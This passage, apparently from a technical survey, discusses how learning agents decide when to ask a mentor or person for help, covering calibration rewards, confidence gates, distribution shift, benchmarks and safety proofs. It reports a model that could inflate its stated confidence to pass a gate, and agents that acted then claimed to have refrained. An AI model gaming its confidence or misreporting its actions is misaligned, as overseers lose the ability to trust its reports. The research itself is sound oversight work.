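Bankruptcy would be a weakness of this design in the pavement example. Suppose the controller with a 60% chance of success owns only 5. At the usual stakes, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30 to the robot's owner. But the controller can't lose more than it has, so the gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 to the controller, which therefore gains by bidding for control. Requiring a deposit of 90 would prevent this, but a new skill has no money to deposit.

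*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang et al., 2020) uses Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If control is worth 6 to a subsystem and the best rival bid is 4, the subsystem wins and gains 2. Bidding above 6 would change the result only if a rival had bid more than 6, and the subsystem would then pay more than control was worth. Bidding below 6 could only make it lose auctions it should have won. The design also gives each subsystem a clone, so that the second-highest bid matches the winner's own valuation and the subsystem that acted before receives an accurate signal of that value through the price.

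With these auctions, the best overall behaviour is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no subsystem gains by changing only its own bids. That result assumes each subsystem knows what control is worth to it. Chang and colleagues also give algorithms for learning these values through experience, but the existence of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that learning reaches it. The auction also makes bids honest only about what control is worth to the bidder. If that value leaves out the harm to a pedestrian the bidder hits, its honest bid will be too high.

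### Training language models to report their confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a language model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

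Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic penalty is $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so it has no upper limit. Under this penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% scores zero. Under the Brier penalty, the honest answer scores 0.36 on average.

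Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on other tasks | AUROC on other tasks |
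| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward improved calibration and discrimination and had little effect on accuracy. On HotpotQA itself, a second model trained to judge the first one's answers did almost as well, so the reward's clearer advantage is in discrimination on the six other question sets. The calibration error on those sets was still 0.21, which is large for a gate with a threshold of 0.90.

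*RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning, before its final answer. The aim is to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

Damani and colleagues' training scored every answer, whatever confidence the model stated. The incentive changes if a gate discards answers below 70% confidence during training and gives them a reward of zero. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the model reports 60%, it gets no reward, but if it reports 70%, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.91 − 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.35. Reporting 70% gives a positive expected reward for any answer with more than a 35% chance of being correct, so the model would not stay calibrated.

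The designer can fix this by giving a fixed reward of 0.49, the square of the threshold, for every answer that goes to the fallback. Claiming 70% for the 60% answer then earns less than sending it to the fallback, while an honest 80% answer earns 0.64 and goes through. This works because Damani and colleagues' reward is exactly twice the share payment above, with a correct answer worth 1, but lacks a value for the fallback, which the fixed reward supplies. Like the gain in the earlier example, the fixed reward has to change with the threshold.

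Keeping the gate out of training is simpler. Damani and colleagues used confidence to help choose among several answers, but only after training, when no reward could teach the model to exploit the choice. This protection is lost if a company later retrains the model on logs and rewards only the answers that passed the gate. It also doesn't stop an agent from inflating its confidence if it works out during a task that a higher number will get its patch accepted.

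For retraining, the company also needs to know how the blocked actions would have turned out. This is easy for the bug-fixing agent, because an engineer can test a sample of rejected patches in an isolated copy of the software. The company has no equally safe way to find out whether the delivery robot could have squeezed past the van.

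## Testing the gate in unfamiliar situations

A subsystem can report its confidence without distortion and still be wrong about situations it has never encountered. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a new district where 5% of the stretches contain something new to it, such as tram tracks. If the habit controller again succeeds on 98% of familiar stretches and 18% of unfamiliar ones, it fails on about 1.9 familiar and 4.1 unfamiliar stretches out of every 100. About two-thirds of the failures therefore come from stretches that the old log doesn't cover, so the gate is most needed in situations where nobody has checked its estimates.

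Researchers call this a *distribution shift*, a change from the situations in which a system learned or passed its tests to the ones it now faces.

### Strange images, hidden ice and the wrong door

Unfamiliar situations cause different problems, and no single signal detects them all. Suppose the council paints a pavement bright blue. The camera images are unlike any in the training data, but the habit controller drives as well as ever. Now suppose thin ice covers a slope. The images look like ordinary damp pavement, so the controller steers with high confidence and the wheels slip.

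Suppose a customer asks a delivery robot to bring a parcel to a side door. In training, every parcel went to the main entrance, so the robot has learned to drive to main entrances. It passes the side door without hitting anything and stops at the main entrance. Its 97% confidence in each stretch of the route is correct, but that figure measures only the chance of getting through the stretch, not of reaching the right door.

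| Signal | Blue pavement (harmless) | Ice (the controller fails) | Side door (wrong goal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty about which action to take | possible false alarm | usually no alarm | usually no alarm |
| Novelty of the camera image | false alarm | no alarm | alarm only if the door itself looks new |
| Errors in predicting the effects of actions | no alarm | alarm once the wheels slip | no alarm |
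| Comparing the result with the request | no alarm | alarm after the failure | alarm on arrival |

The signals that work for the ice and the side door tend to come late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats *earliness*, or whether an estimate triggers while the agent can still recover, as a separate property of the estimate.

A novelty detector can flag an unfamiliar input before the robot moves. One common method, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map familiar inputs to points close to a fixed centre. A new input's novelty score is the distance between its mapped point and that centre, and the gate requests help when the score exceeds a threshold.

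Even a good detector raises many false alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose 1% of stretches are novel, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 stretches, it flags 90 novel ones and 495 familiar ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are for something new. Some of those will be for harmless changes, such as a blue pavement.

### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

The side door resembles a well-known case in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The paper distinguishes this behavior from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets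 stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

More varied training can prevent the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. A designer who knows what might change should therefore vary it in training, and the gate has to handle the changes that nobody thought of.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave such an agent a *mentor*, a more competent person or system that it can ask what to do, with a penalty for each request. Their mentor was a second network that had trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the gate called the mentor, it chose the agent's next action. They ran each gate on 1,000 levels and compared gates that called the mentor equally often.

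Five of the gates used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One, for example, called the mentor when the agent's most likely action had a probability below a threshold. All five did better than the agent alone, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But they made few calls near the coin. They made most of them at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, after the agent had already made its mistake.

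Two other gates used Deep SVDD, one on the game's images and one on the agent's *internal features*, the numbers its network computes from an image before choosing an action. The gate that used features did better. The one that used images barely beat the uncertainty gates, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels.

Then Trinh and colleagues tried a gate that called the mentor at random, with the same probability at every step. It did significantly better than the uncertainty gates and about as well as the novelty detectors. Random calls are spread throughout the level, so some happen before the agent passes the coin.

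To find out how much better a gate could do, the researchers trained two gates on the test levels, which a designer normally can't do. Both did far better than every other gate, and better than the mentor playing alone. The gate that read the images called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The gate that read the agent's features called the mentor less often when the coin was present (6.1% of the time) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to call near ledges, where coins often were.

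Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's features don't represent the coin, because the agent could succeed in training by running right. The evidence is indirect, and training a classifier to find the coin from those features would test this more directly. If they are right, no threshold on the agent's own confidence could have solved the problem, because its features lacked the information that the gate needed.

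### YRC-Bench

A result from one game might not hold elsewhere. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". Three are simple grid mazes, eleven are video games and five are tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, a *novice* masters a set of training tasks and is then tested on different ones, such as larger mazes, harder levels or blocks in new colours. At every step, the gate decides whether the novice or an expert acts, so control can return to the novice after the expert takes over. The gate has no interaction with the expert before the test.

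The gate's score is the reward from the task minus a penalty for every step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert gets 10 points over 50 steps, its average is 0.2, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.1 per expert step, and a gate that uses the expert for 20 steps loses 2 points. At $\alpha = 1$, a gate that always uses the expert scores roughly zero. Since users differ in how they value an expert's time, Danesh and colleagues scored each gate at several values of $\alpha$ and combined the results.

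They compared 23 methods and trained or tuned more than 2,600 gates:

- Three fixed rules used the novice always, the expert always, or a coin toss at each step.
- One method called the expert at random with a tuned probability.
- Five methods set a threshold on the novice's uncertainty about its next action.
- Seven used Deep SVDD on different combinations of the raw observation, the novice's internal features and its action probabilities.
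- Seven trained a gate by reinforcement learning on the same combinations. These "oracle" gates trained on the test tasks with the expert present, so they only show what is possible.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and random handover beat more sophisticated methods in several. The uncertainty thresholds did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although the novelty detectors had done better in the CoinRun study. A designer therefore can't assume that a signal that worked well in one setting will work well in another.

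Oracle gates that read the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that read only the novice's internal signals. This fits the explanation for CoinRun, since a novice trained only to do its task may not keep the information a gate needs. The result shows that the raw observations contain useful information, but these gates had practised on the test tasks, so it is unclear whether a gate could learn to use that information from the training tasks alone.

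### Simulating a shift with a weakened novice

The designer also has to choose a threshold without seeing the test tasks. On the training tasks the novice hardly ever needs help, so the best setting there would be never to call. Danesh and colleagues get around this by giving everyone a different role:

1. They train a weakened copy of the novice, for example for half as long, or on 10 demonstrations instead of 100.
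2. The weakened copy plays the novice, and the real novice plays the expert.
3. They run each candidate gate with this pair on the training tasks and keep the gate with the best score.

In 14 of the 19 environments, the best method used this trick. Replacing the trick with selection based on the real test conditions improved the results noticeably in only two environments, while replacing the candidate gates with oracle gates improved them substantially in ten. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the candidates are too simple. That may be true, but the oracle gates were also trained on the test tasks, which could also explain the improvement.

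The trick assumes that the designer knows roughly how badly the novice will do after the shift, because the weakened copy should do about equally badly on the training tasks. Danesh and colleagues accepted a copy if its earnings on the training tasks were at most five times what the novice earned after the shift and at most half of what the novice earned on the training tasks. They left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable copy, so the good results come from cases where the method could work.

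The simulated test also assumes that an undertrained agent fails in the same way as a well-trained agent in an unfamiliar place, but their failures can differ a lot. An undertrained habit controller may waver at every junction, which an uncertainty threshold would detect, whereas the fully trained one drives onto the ice without hesitation. Because the test uses the training tasks, it contains no unfamiliar images and can't show how a novelty detector will respond to them.

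### Language models that can ask a person

Like the robot at the side door, a language model with a missing instruction can do competent work on the wrong task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 150 software tasks and 150 database questions, removing or obscuring three to five pieces of necessary information in each. A database question might refer to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps become apparent only after the model has started work. The model could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only if the question was about one of the gaps.

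The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

On the database questions, GPT-5.4 asked about 23% of the gaps and Claude about 61%. To penalise models that ask too much, Trinh and colleagues combine this share (recall) with the share of questions that were relevant (precision):

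$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that resolves four of five gaps in its instructions by asking fifty questions, 8% of them relevant, scores only 14.5%. But every task in the benchmark requires asking questions, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model interrupts people when its instructions are complete.

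*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors with pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other is the same except for one change that should make the agent stop, such as a conflicting record or a broken tool. The agent passes only if it acts on the first and refuses or asks about the second. An agent that ignores the change and acts with probability $p$ passes with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 25%. Across 263 pairs, the best of 17 models passed 59.5% and the average was 45.7%. The models were better at acting when they should (81%) than at stopping when they should (59%).

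In both experiments, models often had the information they needed and went ahead anyway. When agents could discover a change only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. These failures look easier to fix than the one in CoinRun, because a separate gate that reads the agent's outputs could act on the information the agent ignores.

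Training may help too. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database questions also helped with software, and vice versa.

Knowing when to ask still depends on good estimates of accuracy, and a model's estimates can be better in some fields than in others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, inferred from models' behaviour how accurate they took themselves to be. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. They also trained another model to apply the cost rule for escalating. In a field it had not trained on, it made perfect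 decisions as long as the prompt stated the expected accuracy. Without that figure, it made up its own and decided correctly about 84% of the time.

Random handover is a strong baseline for language models as well. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and passed its uncertain steps to a larger one. The small model alone succeeded 68% of the time and the large one 78%. The best uncertainty gate reached 81%, while random handover, tuned to make the same number of calls to the large model, reached 77%. Of the gate's 13-point gain over the small model, about 9 points come from calling the large model at all, and chance could explain the other 4.

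### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

None of these gates comes with a guarantee, but *conformal prediction* provides one by using past cases to choose the threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take spoken or written instructions. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should ask which bowl to use.

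KnowNo sets its threshold as follows:

1. Collect $N$ example situations, 400 in the experiments. In each, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability. A person marks the correct option.
3. For each example $i$, compute $\kappa_i = 1 - f_i$, where $f_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
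4. Choose a permitted failure rate $\varepsilon$. Sort the values of $\kappa$ from lowest to highest, and let $\hat q$ be the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$.
5. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 400 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the robot uses the 341st value. If that value is 0.93, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.07. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.75 and the metal one 0.15, it keeps both and asks. A gate that followed the most likely option would have chosen the plastic bowl without asking.

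The guarantee holds because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 341/401, or 85%, chance of being among the lowest 341, and in those cases the robot keeps the correct option. The model's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, and a worse model only makes the robot ask more often. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%, while planning success stayed at about 87%.

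That 85% is an average over possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set could give less. To be 99% sure that a particular set of 400 examples gives at least 85%, the designer has to aim for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step in the sequence, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. A real robot arm that sorted toy food completed 74% of tasks, against a target of 75%. It asked for help in 92% of tasks, and without help it completed 38%.

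The guarantee covers the robot and its helper together, so the robot could fail more often when it acts alone. If it asks for help in 67 of 100 cases, all 15 permitted failures could, in the worst case, fall among the other 33, making 45% of its solo actions wrong. The guaranteed 85% success rate is also an average, so the rate on ambiguous instructions could be much lower.

Ren and colleagues also require that the text given to the language model describe the scene correctly, that the robot be able to carry out the steps, and that the person answer truthfully. If an object detector mistakes the metal bowl for plastic, the robot can keep a single option and start a fire without formally violating the guarantee.

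Under distribution shift, the counting argument fails because the new situation no longer comes from the same source as the examples. If the robot moves to a kitchen where 20% of situations are of a kind the examples never covered, and the rest are as before, the guarantee falls to 0.8 × 85%, or 68%. The user gets no warning of this. If the language model is confidently wrong in the new situations, fewer options reach the threshold, so the robot asks less often.

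Collecting new examples restores the guarantee. Labelling 400 took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a new kitchen. Collecting examples is harder for the delivery robot on ice, where finding the correct answer could mean a crash. It also doesn't help when nobody has noticed the shift.

### A test procedure for a gate

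The following procedure tests a gate under new conditions, in simulation or a closed yard where failures could hurt someone.

1. Hold out whole conditions, such as all rain or one entire district, instead of a random sample of stretches. A random sample contains the same mix as the training data and so tests no shift. Include at least one harmless change, one in which a subsystem fails on familiar-looking input, and one that moves the goal. Use some held-out conditions to tune the threshold and keep the others for a single final test.

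2. Test in pairs. Run the same stretch with and without the problem, and count a pass only if the robot drives on in one and stops in the other. This exposes gates that look safe because they call for everything.

3. Leave the handovers switched on. Once a stronger system takes over, the weaker one meets situations that it would not have reached alone, and its confidence scores shift. Piatrashyn and colleagues found this effect small in their simulations, but a test that only scores old logs would miss it completely.

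4. Compare the gate with random handover at equal cost. If the gate uses 50 minutes of the operator's time, the random version should use 50 minutes too, spread over the same stretches. Equal numbers of calls are not enough if one gate's calls last longer.

5. Compare it with each subsystem alone. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) let GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, either control a robot directly or call on a separately trained control policy. The combination beat both of its parts on ten tasks but did worse than the better one on thirteen. It also failed in 59 episodes that the model had solved by itself.

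6. Record when each call came and whether it helped. A call after the collision should not count as a success, and nor should a call that changes nothing. *LEASH* (2026), a method for handing computer tasks to a stronger model, has the same weakness as a cascade that relies only on the cheap model's confidence: its score can mislead when both models struggle with the same task.

7. Count failures by severity. For agents that should have stopped, Liu and colleagues separate those that halted without explanation (18% of runs), those that carried on as if nothing were wrong (20%), and those that took the action and then claimed to have refrained (3%). The last group is the smallest and the most dangerous, because the user believes that nothing has happened.

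Severity can reverse a comparison. Suppose a stall loses 20 and a collision 1,000, and both gates use the same amount of the operator's time over 1,000 unfamiliar stretches:

| Gate | Stalls | Collisions | All failures | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence gate | 30 | 5 | 35 | 5,600 |
| Random handover | 48 | 2 | 50 | 2,960 |

The confidence gate has fewer failures, but its loss is nearly twice as large. It may be calling the operator when the robot is stuck and leaving the controller in charge near fast cyclists. The difference could also be luck, since two equally safe gates would split seven collisions at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. The designer should therefore test dangerous scenes much more often than they normally occur, then weight the results by their normal frequency. Rare accidents also require much longer tests: 149 stretches without a failure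 support a 98% success rate, but ruling out a collision rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 stretches without a collision.

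## What can be proved about asking for help

Testing a gate shows only how it behaves in the conditions tested. For other conditions, a designer would like a proof that an agent able to ask for help will avoid disaster. Such proofs exist, but each depends on assumptions about the world and about whoever answers the agent's questions.

### Why a good average is not enough

If each step has a 99.9% chance of being safe, an agent gets through 1,000 steps without a disaster only 37% of the time. At 99.999% per step, it does so 99% of the time. To keep the total risk near 1% over $T$ steps, the risk per step must stay near $0.01/T$, so an agent that runs ten times as long must have a tenth of the risk at each step.

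Most learning theory aims for good average performance. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and *regret* is how much worse a learner does than some reference policy. A learner usually counts as successful if its regret per step shrinks to zero. For example, a learner that makes about $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes in $T$ steps makes 32 mistakes in 1,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so its error rate falls from 3.2% to 0.1%. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of wrecking a robot, the robot's chance of surviving the run falls from 72% to less than 0.01%.

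Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore use a different target. At each step $t$, the agent observes an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If $\pi$ is the mentor's policy, the regret is

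$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

This total must approach zero as the planned length of the run, $T$, grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks must also approach zero, since otherwise it could ask at every step.

The agent never sees the payoffs. A robot that gets down an icy slope in one piece doesn't learn whether its risk was one in ten or one in a million. It has to learn from the mentor's answers alone, and it needs some way to apply an answer to situations other than the one it asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: for some number $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

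$$\lvert \mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x')) \rvert \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the difference in safety between taking the mentor's action for $x$ and reusing her action for $x'$. If the two situations are close together, the difference is small.

### A world that defeats rare questions

Local generalization alone is not enough to guarantee that an agent avoids catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks for help less and less often, there are worlds in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause one.

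The proof builds such a world from many small, unrelated problems. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a small risk that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is the safe one, so an answer in one section gives no information about any other. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization (with $L = 1$).

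If the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, there are at least 9,000 sections in which it never asks. It can only guess in those sections, and it picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

An agent that asked 10,000 well-placed questions would be safe in this world but would fail in another world with finer sections. But finer sections also mean smaller risks. With as many sections as steps, even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving. The argument therefore works only if there are far more sections than questions and far fewer sections than steps, which is always possible in a long run if questions become rare.

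This is a worst case, and few real pavements are laid out at random. But it shows that no rule for when to ask for help can make up for a mentor whose behaviour has no learnable pattern.

### An algorithm that works

Plaut and colleagues' second assumption is that the mentor's policy follows a pattern, meaning that it belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The class "drive if the slope is below some limit, otherwise take the detour" has a VC dimension of 1. It can't produce every combination on two slopes, because no limit gives "detour" on the gentler one and "drive" on the steeper one. The coin-toss world needs a class with a VC dimension of 10,000.

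A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in one place. Without this limit, an opponent who picked each input exactly could keep choosing slopes on which the remaining candidates disagree. The proof holds even against such an opponent for classes that meet a stricter condition, a finite *Littlestone dimension*.

Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and share of questions both approach zero. In outline, it repeats four steps:

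1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, whatever the situation. Lower the weight of every candidate policy that would have answered differently.
2. Pick a candidate at random according to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
3. Among the stored examples in which the mentor chose that same action, find the one closest to the present situation.
4. If even that example is too far away, ask the mentor, do what she does and store the example. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

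Suppose the delivery robot has three candidate policies: drive on slopes below 4, 6 or 8 degrees, and otherwise take a detour. The mentor's limit is 6 degrees. An example counts as familiar if it is within half a degree, and none of the random questions falls on these six stretches.

| Slope | Proposal | Nearest example with that action | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0° | drive | none | asks, and drives |
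| 2.3° | drive | 0.3° away | drives |
| 7.0° | detour | none | asks, and takes the detour |
| 7.2° | drive | 5.2° away | asks, and takes the detour |
| 5.7° | drive | 3.7° away | asks, and drives |
| 6.1° | drive | 0.4° away | drives, though the mentor would not |

On the fourth stretch, the robot has an example only 0.2 degrees away, but the mentor took the detour in that example, so it does not show that driving is safe. A plain novelty detector would have let the robot drive because the example is so close.

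Driving the last stretch is a mistake. The distance check did not prevent it but did limit the damage, because the mentor chose to drive on a slope only 0.4 degrees gentler. If $L$ is 0.001 per degree, the mistake adds at most 0.0004 to the risk of a catastrophe. The random questions make such mistakes rarer by reducing the weight on the 8-degree policy.

Both parts are necessary for the total risk to shrink. With a single input such as slope, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 10 mistakes in 1,000 steps, each adding at most $0.01L$ to the risk. In a million steps it makes about 100 mistakes, but with a much stricter limit on familiarity, so each adds at most $0.0001L$. The most that all the mistakes together can add therefore falls from about $0.1L$ to $0.01L$. The share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help also falls, from about 32% to 10%.

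The algorithm asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, or at random, and never uses a confidence report. A subsystem that is wrongly certain about a steep slope would therefore still have to ask before driving on it. Asking at random was also hard to beat in the CoinRun experiments.

### When one action changes everything after it

A delivery robot could avoid catastrophe by never leaving the depot, but it also has to make deliveries. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in a world where actions affect all later situations and nobody resets the agent after a failure.

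A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't reverse that choice.

Some earlier work avoids this by judging the agent only on the situations it reaches. By that standard, a robot that has driven into a canal is doing well if nobody could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compare their total rewards. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven then has a regret of $T - 1$, nearly the maximum.

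The proof relies on the fact that a mistake can at worst ruin every remaining step. So if an algorithm keeps its total extra risk below $R$ in every world the assumptions allow, it loses at most $(T+1)R$ in reward over $T$ steps. With a total extra risk of 0.001 over 10,000 steps, the expected loss is at most about ten steps' worth of reward. The familiarity check can also be added to any learner that predicts the mentor's actions well enough, not just the one in the first paper.

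The result covers infinitely many possible situations, whereas the earlier guarantees of this kind reviewed in the paper, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, cover only a finite number. That matters for a robot with a camera, which never sees exactly the same image twice.

### Accurate or silent

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard, called KWIK. For every input, the learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or reply "I don't know" and then observe the outcome. A single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of "I don't know" replies must also stay within a limit.

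In one of their examples, a bar has ten regular customers. One is an instigator, and a fight breaks out whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either of them is. The learner starts with a list of all 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, and makes a prediction only when every pair still on the list gives the same answer. If a fight breaks out on a night when only Ann and Bob are in, one of them must be the instigator and neither can be the peacemaker, which leaves 16 pairs. The learner can now predict a fight whenever only those two are in, but if Ann comes by herself, it still has to say "I don't know". Each time it says this, it then sees whether a fight breaks out, which rules out at least one pair, so it says it at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the result for every possible set of customers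 could have to say it 1,024 times.

An ideal gate would do this, but it can require asking the operator a very large number of questions. Suppose a route is safe if it meets a certain set of conditions, and that set is an unknown selection from a list of $n$. A learner that is allowed to guess finds the rule after at most $n + 1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to reply "I don't know" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. For 40 conditions, that is 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. The guesser's only mistakes are calling safe routes unsafe, which does little harm if the robot can stop and later find out that the route was safe. For such a robot, requiring perfect accuracy in both directions would waste the operator's time.

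Chance makes the standard harder still. To learn a success rate to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of being further off, the method that Li and colleagues give needs

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

observations. For an accuracy of one percentage point and a $\delta$ of 1%, that is about 26,500 trials for each kind of situation. A gate near a threshold of 0.99 would need even finer estimates.

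Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study a learner that may make a limited number of mistakes in return for fewer "I don't know" replies. Limiting the number of mistakes does little to help if any one of them can be fatal. The distance check addresses this by limiting how bad each mistake can be.

### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that reasons about how the world works instead of measuring familiarity. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which predict the results of its actions. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level $\beta$, and picks the plan whose worst result among those models is best.

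Suppose the robot can cross a trench on a new metal plate or go around. It assigns 90% probability to a model in which the plate holds, 8% to one in which the plate is slippery, and 2% to one in which it collapses. Crossing is worth 1, 0.4 and 0 in these models, respectively, and going around is always worth 0.6.

| $\beta$ | Models considered | Worst case, crossing | Worst case, going around | Choice |
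| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | holds | 1.0 | 0.6 | cross |
| 0.95 | holds, slippery | 0.4 | 0.6 | go around |
| 0.99 | all three | 0 | 0.6 | go around |

An agent that chose by average value would cross, since crossing is worth 0.93 on average. If there were no way around, the most pessimistic agent would find a worst case of zero for every option and hand the decision to its mentor. It also hands over the decision if, under a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor, the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin.

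Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking approaches zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is not too complex to detect, the probability that the agent will be the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1 - \beta}{w_E}$$

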